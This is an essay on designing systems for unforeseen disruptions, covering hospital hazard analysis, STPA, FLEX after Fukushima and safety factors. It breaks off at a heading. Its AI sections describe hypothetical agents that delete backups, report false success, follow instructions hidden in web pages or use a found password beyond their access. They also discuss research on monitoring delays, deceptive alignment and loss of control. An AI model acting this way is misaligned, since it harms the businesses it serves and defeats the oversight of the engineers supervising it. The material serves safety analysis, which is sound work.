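# Designing systems for disruptions nobody imagined, and the limits of doing so with AI

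## What it means to design for a disruption nobody imagined

Systems engineering treats equipment, software, people and procedures as one system, and covers how they fit together and how they fare from first design to retirement. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the discipline's professional body, defines an engineered system in *System and SE Definitions* as one that people design or adapt for an "anticipated operational environment". Its *Systems Engineering* gives managing risk as the goal of all the discipline's activities. Engineers therefore manage the risks they find in the environment they anticipate, but the system has to work in the actual environment, which may differ.

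A disruption is any event or condition that reduces what a system can do. Systems engineers also call it "adversity". An unforeseen disruption is one that the designers did not list and so left out of their calculations. Designing for it means choosing features that should help even though nobody can name the event in advance.

### The ordinary method, and where it stops

Hospitals illustrate the usual approach because US federal rules require health-care facilities to carry out a hazard vulnerability analysis, according to *Hazard Vulnerability/Risk Assessment* (2025) from ASPR TRACIE, the US government's information service on health emergencies. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions, though planners' forms also use the word for outside events such as floods. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Appendix B* (2025), written for long-term care homes,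 describes the steps. Planners list the hazards and score each one for probability, using past incidents, historical data and manufacturers' statistics. They also score the harm it would do and how well the facility has prepared, then multiply the scores. Finally, they rank the results, choose a minimum score, and leave hazards that fall below it out of the plan.

Engineers have a more exact version of the same idea. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, write the risk of a system as a sum over scenarios s₁ to sₙ, where C is the harm a scenario does and Pr its probability:

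risk = C(s₁) × Pr(s₁) + C(s₂) × Pr(s₂) + … + C(sₙ) × Pr(sₙ)

In this example, a hospital has one backup generator at street level, and harm is measured in hours without power. The figures below are invented, but the procedure is standard.

| Hazard | Expected hours lost per year | Safeguard | Expected hours after the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator fails to start in a grid outage | 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 | Second generator | 0.005 × 8 = 0.04 |
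| Fuel runs out in a long outage | 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 | Larger tank | 0.001 × 24 = 0.024 |
| Flood water reaches the generator | 0.02 × 48 = 0.96 | Move the generators to the roof | 0.001 × 48 = 0.048 |
| Total | 1.60 | | 0.112 |

The remaining risk is about seven minutes a year, and the hospital accepts it. But suppose the circuits that carry power from the generators to the wards are in the basement, and nobody thought of them. The same flood still cuts the power, so moving the generators has not reduced the risk from flooding. That risk is still 0.96 hours a year, and the true total is 1.02 hours, nine times what the engineers calculated. They could not have discovered this from the three listed rows, because the sum leaves out any scenario that isn't on the list. As the engineers deal with the listed hazards, the ones they left off make up a growing share of the real risk.

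The example resembles what happened at NYU Langone Medical Center in New York. After Hurricane Irene in 2011, the hospital spent several million dollars on flood protection, according to ProPublica's *NYU's Backup System Undone by Key Part in Flooded Basement*. It removed its street-level generators, relied on rooftop ones, and built a flood-resistant house for the fuel pumps, but it left part of the distribution circuitry in the basement. When Hurricane Sandy flooded the basement in 2012, much of the hospital lost power and its leaders decided to evacuate. Nearby Bellevue Hospital had a similar arrangement, with generators high up and fuel pumps and tanks below, according to CBS News' *What caused generators to fail at NYC hospitals?*.

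A longer list of hazards helps up to a point. ASPR TRACIE's *Evaluation of Hazard Vulnerability Assessment Tools* (2024) counts 61 ready-made hazards in the widely copied tool from the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, 67 in a federal toolkit and 120 in one from Children's Hospital Colorado. Lists also grow after each disaster. FEMA's *New York’s Bellevue Hospital takes mitigation steps after Hurricane Sandy* reports that the hospital put much of its replacement equipment above the 500-year flood level. This changed the hospital's design basis, the set of events a system has to withstand. The change was surely sensible, but it prepared the hospital for another flood.

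### Risk and uncertainty

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains the gap with decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and under uncertainty when they don't know them or know them too imprecisely. Under uncertainty, they may not even know what the outcomes are. Betting at roulette is a decision under risk, while choosing between two dinner parties is a decision under uncertainty. Hansson argues that, strictly, only idealised dice, coins and roulette wheels give clean cases of risk, so engineers who treat a real design as a problem of risk have simplified it.

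Some of the simplification is harmless, since past experience gives decent failure rates for many components. The simplification fails for new materials, complex new software and the reactions of users. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, have driven faster or braked later. A new type of failure that nobody foresaw also always remains possible.

To illustrate the practical consequence, Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than 1 billion dollars per life saved. Hansson holds that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. As an invented example, suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the ship has a one in a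 hundred chance of sinking. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Nobody knows the real odds of an unknown mistake, which is why Hansson calls this uncertainty.

One reasonable reply is that, in the standard theory of rational choice, a decision maker merges both kinds of ignorance into a single probability, a degree of belief, and acts on that, as Paté‐Cornell (2012) explains in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*. Paté‐Cornell adds that a decision maker may also be averse to ambiguity, and so care how well founded the probability is. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) gives an example. Most people would assign heads a probability of one half both for an ordinary coin and for a strange coin they may not inspect, though they know far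 more about the ordinary one. The association therefore proposes that a company should reject a risk that meets the numerical limit by only a small or moderate margin when the knowledge behind the number is not strong.

That rule is useful for events somebody has thought of, but it doesn't help with events that have no number. Hansson's argument also has a weakness. Any calculation might be wrong, so the argument alone would justify any extra safeguard at any price. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats largely because they cost little compared with a ship and work regardless of what opened the hull.

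### Three kinds of unforeseen event

People call very different things unforeseeable, and the differences decide what a designer could have done.

The Norwegian association's example of an event nobody had conceived of is a new type of virus, unknown to the whole scientific community. No amount of consultation would have put it on the list. The association distinguishes such events from those that other specialists knew about but the analysts missed, which they might have identified by asking more people. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk*, makes the same distinction and argues that the types need different measures.

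People did imagine other events but dismissed them as too unlikely. Until around 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. The experiments supporting this belief used too little gas, and later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. NYU Langone also dismissed the risk of flooding. The National Weather Service had forecast a surge of up to 11 feet, but hospital officials remembered that Irene had flooded nothing. They had "no reason to think this would be any specific risk", the vice president for facilities told ProPublica. The hospital had even bought the equipment for a new power plant whose completion would move the circuits upstairs. The remedy for this sort of error is to re-examine the evidence behind the low probability.

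The last kind is a combination of familiar events. A blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well, is on every drilling company's list of hazards. In the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, the crew misjudged the results of a pressure test and missed signs in the log data that fluid was entering the well, the diverter system failed to lead the gas away, and the valve meant to cut and seal the pipe did not seal it. Each of these failures was imaginable, but a list that gives each hazard its own row has no row for the four together. The number of combinations also grows too fast for anyone to list them all, since 61 hazards make 1,830 pairs and 35,990 triples.

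An event can be rare without belonging to any of these groups. The association contrasts them with the "perfect storm", a rare meeting of weather systems that experts understand well enough to calculate how often waves of a given height will occur. That is risk in Hansson's sense, and ordinary methods can handle it. Whether an event is unforeseen also depends on the observer. An accident with a probability of one in 10,000 on one oil installation has a probability of about one in 100 across a hundred of them, so a regulator may expect an event that will surprise the crew it happens to. Paté‐Cornell complains that governments and companies have used both metaphors, the black swan and the perfect storm, as excuses to wait for an accident before acting.

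### Robustness, resilience and brittleness

Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances of the kinds and sizes a system was designed for. A sea wall built for a three-metre surge is robust against a two-metre one. Brittleness is a sudden collapse of performance when events exceed the limits a system can handle. A system can easily be both. Paglioni and colleagues observe that a system engineers have tuned for maximum reliability in normal operation may be brittle when something outside their models happens.

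Resilience is the broader term. *System Resilience*, by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, gives the INCOSE resilience working group's definition: "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". The adversity may be internal or external, malicious or accidental, expected or unexpected. Resilience has three objectives: avoiding adversity by reducing exposure to it, withstanding adversity by resisting the loss of capability, and recovering by restoring lost capability. At NYU Langone, circuits on a higher floor would have avoided the water, and the rooftop generators withstood it. The hospital recovered after about an hour, when staff reached the pump house and reset the fuel pumps, restoring power to the intensive care units.

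Some researchers count only what happens after a disruption as resilience. INCOSE's group also includes preparation, which makes the term more useful to designers but also rather broad. Resilience is also hard to measure. The Norwegian association asks how anyone could measure the way a body will cope with illnesses nobody yet knows. For engineers who want a single measure, Brtis and colleagues recommend the expected availability of the required capability, weighted by probability and summed across the scenarios under consideration. This measure is awkward for unforeseen disruptions because it depends on a list of scenarios, so a system can score well even if it has been examined only against disruptions somebody thought of.

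### A short history, and a catalogue of heuristics

The ideas came from several fields. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling described how living systems absorb change and keep functioning. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that we should expect serious accidents in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006), which turned attention to how people and organisations cope with surprise, and Woods later developed a theory of how systems adapt. According to Brtis and colleagues, the word "resilience" entered systems engineering in about 2006. In *Resilience principles for engineered systems* (2013), Jackson and Ferris gathered the scattered advice and compared it with case studies from fire protection, aviation, railways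 and power distribution. Their catalogue has 14 main principles and 20 supporting ones, which apply in narrower conditions. *Principles for Resilient Design* (Jackson, 2016) lists them all.

| Main principle | What it means | Supporting principles |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Withstand a disruption of the design size | Margin; hardening; context spanning; limit degradation |
| Restructuring | Reorganise the system | Authority escalation; regroup |
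| Reparability | Restore damaged parts | |
| Drift correction | Notice and correct movement towards the limits | Detection; corrective action; independent review |
| Cross-scale interaction | Let every part communicate and cooperate with every other | Knowledge between nodes; human monitoring; automated system monitoring; intent awareness; informed operator; internode impediment |
| Complexity avoidance | Add no needless complexity | Reduce variability |
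| Functional redundancy | Have physically different ways to do a critical task | |
| Physical redundancy | Have identical, independent branches for a critical task | |
| Defence in depth | Have two or more ways to deal with one vulnerability | |
| Human in the loop | Keep people where the task needs human thought | Automated function; reduce human error; human in control |
| Loose coupling | Use delays between parts to limit cascading failures | Containment |
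| Modularity | Spread functions so that the rest survive the loss of one part | |
| Neutral state | Let people hold off acting until they have judged the situation | |
| Reduce hidden interactions | Remove harmful interactions between parts | |

Jackson says most of these rules are heuristics, practices that experts adopted from experience, and a designer can expect them to work most of the time. Their sources include books and accident inquiries, but also an email, a remark at a tutorial in Utrecht and a meeting with San Francisco fire officers. Jackson also warns that every principle has a vulnerability, so building it in may itself cause an occasional failure. At NYU Langone, detection followed by corrective action caused such a failure. Sensors in the fuel vault detected the water and automatically shut off the pumps, and the generators lost their fuel in the middle of the storm.

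The principles can also conflict. Links that let every part cooperate with every other can also spread a failure, and each spare branch makes the system more complex. Jackson and Ferris concluded that designers must generally combine principles, and Jackson gives the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 as an example. The aircraft could not absorb the impact of the geese it hit, but alternative sources of power and control, and a skilled pilot, made up for that failure. The airline lost the aircraft, but everyone on board survived. Jackson counts this outcome as resilient because resilience requires an acceptable result, not a full recovery. The example is persuasive, but it was chosen after the event. Jackson concedes that very few systems built on these principles have faced the threat their designers predicted, so the principles have had little direct testing even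 against foreseen disruptions.

### Where AI comes in

An AI model can be a component of the system being designed, such as software that forecasts a hospital's demand for electricity and decides when to start the generators. Hansson notes that engineers struggle to estimate the probability of unexpected failures in complex new software. This is harder with a trained model, because its developers shape its behaviour through examples and feedback instead of writing each rule, so they cannot tell from the design what it will do in a situation unlike those in its training.

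AI can also disrupt other systems, including those of organisations that have never bought an AI product. Many organisations may rent the same model from one supplier and lose it at the same time, or a new AI capability may let attackers do something that the designers of a power grid or a bank had assumed was too difficult. Paglioni and colleagues cite an example from ordinary software, the 2024 outages that began when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers at airlines, banks and hospitals.

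## Planning from losses and lost functions instead of causes

A hospital that has discovered the circuits in its basement can add them to its list of hazards, but it still won't know what else the list is missing. Its planners could instead start with what patients need. Patients on ventilators need electricity at the bedside, and planners can write that down without knowing what might cut the power.

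An analyst can work backwards from a loss to find the commands and decisions inside the system that could cause it. A planner can also assume that a vital function has already been lost, for whatever reason, and prepare to restore it. Both methods start from a short list of losses or lost functions, because a system that can fail in thousands of ways usually has only a few outcomes that its owners consider unacceptable.

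### Working backwards: the steps of STPA

The best-known method for working backwards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts with accidents in which no part failed. In one example, car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, and the motion of the ferries triggered the devices. The ferries, cars and devices all worked, so an engineer looking for broken components would have found none.

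STPA begins with losses. A loss can be anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of confidential data or the end of a mission, and they have to choose the losses before the analysis starts. The analyst then names the hazards, which have to be states of the whole system that its designers can control. At a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, because engineers can't control the wind or the location of the nearest town. A failed brake is one possible cause of a hazard, such as a vehicle being too close to an obstacle, rather than a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who have more than about seven to ten hazards to group some of them.

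Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. If the hazard is aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart. A second constraint is that if they do come too close, there must be a way to detect this and prevent a collision. The second constraint is the more valuable one for unforeseen disruptions, because it applies whatever brought the aircraft too close.

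Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller may be a person, a team or a program. It sends commands, called control actions in STPA, to the process below it and receives feedback. It chooses those commands based on its process model, a picture of the process's state that may be wrong.

The analyst then asks when each control action in the diagram would be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities. A hazard may follow because the controller does not give the command, does give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.

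Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed on landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a false touchdown signal. The computer's process model then showed the craft on the ground, so the computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air. Leveson and Thomas describe the same failure in the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Such false signals were normal when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

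### A worked example: an agent that changes live software

In this invented example, an online shop lets an AI agent write changes to the shop's software and release them to customers. An on-call engineer supervises the agent.

The owners name three losses: money, customers' personal data and the ability to trade. All three could result from one hazard, a change in the live software that the company can't reverse before it does serious harm. The constraint is that the company must always be able to reverse a change in time. If it can't, the shop must stop taking orders. In the control structure, the engineer gives the agent tasks and can stop it, and the agent sends changes to a release system that installs them. Feedback comes from error rates, customers' complaints and the agent's summaries of its work.

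| How the command becomes unsafe | Agent releases a change | Engineer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller withholds it | A repair for a known security hole never goes out | The agent carries on deleting order records |
| The controller gives it | The change erases data that older orders need | The agent halts halfway through a repair and leaves the shop half converted |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | New code goes live before the matching change to the database | The stop comes after the agent has deleted the backups |
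| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent goes on releasing changes while errors mount | An automatic restart sets the agent running again |

An engineer may stop an agent too late because an alert waited in a queue, because the engineer trusted a summary in which the agent reported success, or because the engineer saw the problem at once but waited for a manager's approval. To guard against these scenarios, the system needs feedback that does not pass through the agent, authority for the engineer to stop the agent without approval, and backups that the agent cannot delete.

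The protected backups help whether the agent misread its task, followed instructions an attacker hid in a web page, or behaved differently after an upgrade. They would also help against a cause nobody at the shop had considered, which is the method's main advantage here.

The last step is weaker because the scenarios are again a list of causes, and the analyst can miss some. The four questions are also complete only for the control actions shown in the diagram. For example, if the agent finds a password that gives it direct access to the backup store, it could issue a command that the diagram and the analysis both omit.

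### What analysts have found with it

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. They are the method's main proponents, so outside trials would be stronger evidence. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the closest thing to one, a project of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists, with experts from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessment. They then compared their results with faults that had been discovered in service, which they had not known about beforehand. They had found real flaws that separate teams using the standard methods had missed.

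The trial was small, though, and one of the handbook's authors co-wrote the report. Many of its findings are the participants' opinions. Most of them thought STPA would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew about the crashes. The report also says that a team normally needs a facilitator with years of experience, so the method may cost more than the handbook suggests. On the other hand, two engineers at Google found defects in a five-month, part-time pilot, and according to Mylius, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

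Several researchers have since applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius examined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, with monitoring software and human auditors checking its work, and looked for ways confidential code could leak. In one scenario, the staff responsible for shutting down the agent delay because a project is urgent and they lack the authority to overrule research managers. In another, a command to erase the agent's memory leaves some of it behind, and nobody verifies the result. Testing the model alone would reveal neither problem. Mylius concedes that other systematic methods might have found them too.

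In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that can change an AI developer's own software, a case similar to the online shop. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents. Their main STPA example is a stop command that arrives after the harm because the decision procedure is slow or the warning is stuck in a queue. They question, for instance, whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast an agent acts.

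Carlucci and colleagues also used two related techniques. With the first, they looked for gaps in published plans and found that the public documents name someone who can widen an AI system's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. The second, Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find harm that builds up from ordinary work while every part functions. Here the agent's code becomes part of the company's software, which the agent later reads as context for its next task. Over months, the tests meant to catch the agent's errors may come to share its biases. The problem can also arise suddenly, when the company installs a new model overnight and leaves the monitoring tuned to the old one.

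These hazards are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data and did not confirm that any of them occurs. They expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Because they lacked data, they declined to rank the hazards, so a developer would still have to decide which ones to spend money on.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, carried the analysis through to rules that a computer can enforce. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and an agent that resolves calendar clashes moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. The leak happens even though no attacker is involved and every tool works. The researchers list the people affected, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. For privacy, the loss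 is a leak of private information, which leads to the rule that no email may contain details that are private from its recipient. Software outside the agent checks each message before it is sent.

They tested the rules on a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. An automatic checker soon found a sequence of steps that leaked private data without the rules, but once they were added it found none among the limited-length sequences it searched. This is stronger assurance than most AI safeguards give, but it depends on correct labels. If a tool labels a private appointment as public, the rules won't block the email that discloses it.

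### When AI writes the analysis

Because STPA breaks the work into many small questions, analysts can hand some of them to a language model. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote. Current models probably do better, and a reviewer can at least see a wrong entry. Siddique is more concerned about the hazards that engineers stop looking for once they read an AI's draft.

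Suppose a system has 100 safety problems, of which an engineer working alone would find 70 and an AI tool would find 50. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, the engineer finds 35 of the 50 problems the tool missed, and together they find 85. An engineer who reads the tool's draft first may adopt its way of dividing up the problem, spend time checking its entries, and doubt any finding that it lacks. If each of these effects cuts the engineer's chance of finding a problem the tool missed by a fifth, that chance falls from 70% to about 36% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The engineer then adds about 18 problems to the tool's 50, for a total of 68, which is fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

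The figures are invented, and Siddique's argument is a formal model, not an experiment. But it supports a low-effort precaution: have people and AI analyse the system separately, then merge the results. Siddique also points out that before a system goes into use, nobody can verify that an analysis has found every failure that matters.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that itself uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The hazards include unrecorded calls to the model, reports released with known errors, and doctored system descriptions that steer the result.

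### Which hazards should a frontier AI safety case name?

Everything in STPA follows from the losses someone chooses at the start. For frontier AI, that choice is disputed, mainly among people who write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry has used them since 1965.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the harms that different researchers would include in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework many others have followed, consider only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues take a broader view, which includes a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Engineers in other safety-critical industries count any physical or environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological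 harm. A chatbot that flatters distressed users could therefore belong in the safety case by the engineers' standard, but not by Clymer's.

Feakins and colleagues test the narrow definition on a model that has learned the wrong goal. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. A narrow list is practical because developers have limited time, and Mylius recommends that they concentrate on the most damaging hazards, where they have already identified them, instead of trying to cover everything. But somebody may have wrongly left a hazard off the list, which is also the weakness of using a minimum score in a hospital's hazard analysis.

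Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "hazard". Feakins and colleagues follow an international standard that defines it as a potential source of harm, and their example safety case deals with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. In STPA, a deceptive model would be a cause, and the hazard would be a state, such as a model being able to change its own monitoring without anyone noticing. STPA's definition is more useful for unforeseen disruptions, because an argument that rules out sources of harm one by one misses any source not on its list, while a safeguard against the state also works against sources nobody named.

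Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that safety cases cannot replace the work of mapping every path from a hazard to a harm, because they do not attempt it. Scores on capability tests cannot replace it either, because they measure a source of risk but not how likely or how large the harm would be. They want developers to build scenarios of these paths first and base the safety case on them.

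### Assuming the loss: nuclear power after Fukushima

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan, US nuclear regulators adopted the other form of planning, which assumes the function is already lost. Their rules had long required reactors to survive a blackout, the loss of both the grid and the emergency diesel generators, but only for a fixed time, typically four or eight hours, based on how reliable the grid and the diesels were. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi. A tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's design allowed for then flooded generators and switchgear. The blackout lasted for days, and three reactor cores melted.

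In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to prepare for a long loss of power and of normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. Plants have to maintain three functions during such a loss: cooling the reactor core, cooling the spent fuel pools, and keeping the containment building intact. The industry called its programme FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". The NRC also took the usual step of telling plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards.

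| Phase | Source of equipment | Typical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installed in the plant | Batteries, pumps that run on the reactor's own steam |
| 2 | Portable, in storage on the site | Diesel pumps, generators, hoses and cables |
| 3 | Off site | Larger pumps and generators, fuel and supplies |

The plan has to work for every reactor on a site at once, because at Fukushima several failed together. Under the industry's guide, a site should keep one more set of the main portable equipment than it has reactors, so a plant with two reactors keeps three sets. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold the heavier equipment, which is meant to arrive within 24 hours. The industry estimates that all the changes after Fukushima, of which FLEX was a large part, cost about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million for each of the 100 or so reactors then running.

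FLEX still relies on assumptions about causes. Its standard scenario assumes that the plant's batteries still work, although the water at Fukushima disabled batteries too. A portable pump is useless if the same event destroys the shed that holds it, so planners had to decide what the shed must withstand. To do that, they returned to a list of hazards: earthquakes, floods, high winds, snow and ice, and extreme heat. When the NRC turned its order into a permanent rule in 2019, a majority of the commissioners removed a requirement to protect against the newly recalculated floods and earthquakes, so plants only had to meet the older design values.

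The programme came closest to a real test in Iowa on 10 August 2020, when a derecho, a long front of violent thunderstorm winds, cut the Duane Arnold plant off from the grid. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators supplied power for about a day until the grid returned. The crew did not need FLEX to cool the reactor. NRC analysts later estimated the chance that such an event would end in core damage at about 8 in 10,000, just below the level at which the agency calls an event a significant precursor to an accident. Their estimate allowed for the chance that FLEX would have worked if the diesels had failed. The storm is therefore a reason to have a further line of defence, but it is little evidence of whether a crew could connect the pumps in time.

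### Requirements that name the adversity, and designing for surprise

Most buyers want requirements they can test, and such requirements tend to name causes again. MITRE (2021), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, gives a model requirement for a hospital. If bad weather cuts off good-quality power from outside, the hospital must supply backup power to all its life-support circuits within 300 milliseconds, and be able to keep supplying it for up to 72 hours without maintenance or outside help.

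An inspector can check every part of that. But the template includes a slot for the adversity, and if engineers enter bad weather, the requirement doesn't strictly cover a cyberattack that cuts off the same power. They can fix this by removing the weather condition, so that backup power has to start whenever outside power fails. FLEX uses the same logic. But the requirement still covers only failures that begin outside the hospital. A hospital could meet it in full and still lose power because its own basement circuits had flooded, as NYU Langone's did.

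INCOSE (2025) goes further, advising engineers who design for resilience to cyberattacks to observe the system rather than the adversary. They can then specify how quickly the system must detect that something is wrong. For the hospital, this would mean a limit on how long the voltage at the bedside may stay outside its normal range, wherever the fault lies. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), likewise accepts that adversities may be unknown. Engineers can write a requirement that covers unknown adversities, but they still have to choose a known one to test it.

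Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019), in *Rethinking Resilience Analytics*, doubt that better scenarios can solve the problem. They accept that large data sets and machine learning help with rare surprises that somebody has already included in a model. But they argue that for fundamental surprises, which nobody conceived of while building the model, the analysis may be useless, or harmful if people go on trusting it. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Resilience Corner*, a column that presents the argument to the US military, recommends designing for surprise instead of threats, so that systems can cope with "any possible problem instead of only pre-defined threat scenarios".

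The diagnosis is persuasive. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Surprise Theory* explains that infrastructure designers usually base their spending on the ordinary risk calculation, so extreme events can exceed what anyone could afford to protect against. Such a surprise is evidence that people's beliefs about the system were wrong, and they can use it to correct those beliefs. But the slogan is too demanding to use as a specification. No supplier can promise to handle any possible problem, no inspector could confirm it, and every reserve costs money that the buyer could spend elsewhere. Eisenberg and colleagues rely heavily on people's ability to improvise, which is also hard to specify in a contract. The proposal works better as a warning to planners who have met every written requirement and conclude that they are ready.

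### Losses nobody listed and functions nobody can count

Starting from losses makes the first list shorter and easier to check, but the list can still be incomplete. Manufacturers adopted CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 because the chemicals were not flammable or toxic. A careful list of losses from that time would have included fires and poisonings, but it could not have included damage to the ozone layer, because nobody recognised that danger until 1974.

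More often, somebody knows about the loss but has no part in the analysis. The company that fitted anti-theft devices to its rental cars was worried about losing cars, while the stranded ferry service was a loss to someone else. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately limited their analysis to losses for the AI developer. They treated the loss of life, or of human control over critical infrastructure, as losses for society at a higher level. This kept the analysis manageable, but a developer could satisfy every constraint in it and still do serious harm outside the company.

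General-purpose AI creates a further difficulty because its users decide what it is for and keep finding new uses. FLEX, by contrast, is feasible because everyone agrees which three functions of a nuclear plant must not stop. Doshi and colleagues confined their method to agents with a single task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for anything broader. A company has the same trouble when it plans for losing a general-purpose model. Its staff may have begun using the model to check invoices or translate safety instructions without telling anyone, and planners can't arrange substitutes for uses they don't know about.

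Analysts using STPA also need to know who controls what. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues used STPA to trace how people might lose control of AI systems, but they considered only a simple arrangement of one controller and one process. They have not yet fully dealt with groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems with no single controller. They also leave open whether the method would work for AI with general abilities at or above the human level, which is part of a wider debate about how far safety engineering applies to AI.

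For now, the practical approach is to analyse one deployment at a time. The online shop can list its losses and draw its diagram because it knows which systems the agent can reach. The developer that supplies the same model to thousands of companies lacks this information. Each company would also have to repeat at least part of the analysis whenever it gave the agent a new tool.

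## Safety margins and spare capacity

A company that has listed the losses it wants to avoid still has to decide how strong each protection should be. The oldest approach is to make it stronger than the calculations require. An engineer who specifies a thicker beam doesn't have to predict whether the extra strength will be needed because of snow, a crowd or an error in the calculations.

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 safety principles into four groups, one of which is safety reserves. A reserve may be extra strength in a particular part, or spare capacity such as fuel, hospital beds or computing power that nobody has yet assigned to a task.

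### Factors and margins

A safety factor is the load at which something fails divided by the largest load its designers expect. A safety margin is the difference between the two. If a lifting rope breaks at 10 tonnes and the largest expected load is 4 tonnes, the safety factor is 2.5 and the margin is 6 tonnes.

The spare capacity that a safety factor requires grows with the load, while a safety margin stays fixed. A margin of six tonnes is generous for this rope, but on a rope that lifts 400 tonnes it would amount to a factor of only 1.015. Fixed margins suit other problems, such as setting the minimum distance between aircraft. According to Hansson, engineers began to use numerical safety factors in about the second half of the 19th century, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Engineers may now use different factors for different types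 of failure, such as permanent bending and fatigue.

Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover. The examples are invented.

| Source of failure | Example for the rope |
|---|---|
| Higher loads than foreseen | Someone lifts 6 tonnes |
| Worse material than foreseen | One batch of fibre is weak |
| Imperfect theory of the failure | The formula understates wear at the pulley |
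| Unknown failure mechanism | The rope weakens in a way nobody has seen before |
| Human error | The designer misreads a table |

A safety factor of 2.5 covers any cause that removes less than 60% of the rope's strength, whether or not anybody thought of it. It also covers some combinations. If a 10-tonne rope meant for a 4-tonne load has lost 30% of its strength and the load is 50% too heavy, the rope can still hold 7 tonnes and is carrying 6.

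Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probabilities, because they can weigh many loads and break many samples, but they can't do the same for errors in a theory. To calculate how far a formula is wrong, they would need a better formula, and if they had one they would use it instead. For an unknown failure mechanism, they have no record of past events to count. A firm can count only the past design errors that somebody found, and that count is little help in judging its current design. The mistake may be in the calculation itself, as with Hansson's unsinkable ship.

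Estimating the probability of each possible cause of failure would require judgement, but so does choosing a safety factor of 2.5 rather than 2 or 3. The safety factor has the advantage of working without separate estimates for causes nobody understands.

A safety margin protects only against problems that increase the load or reduce the strength. If the hook opens, the load falls no matter how thick the rope is. At NYU Langone, generators twice as large would not have helped, because the distribution circuits were under water.

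### Why data run out in the tails

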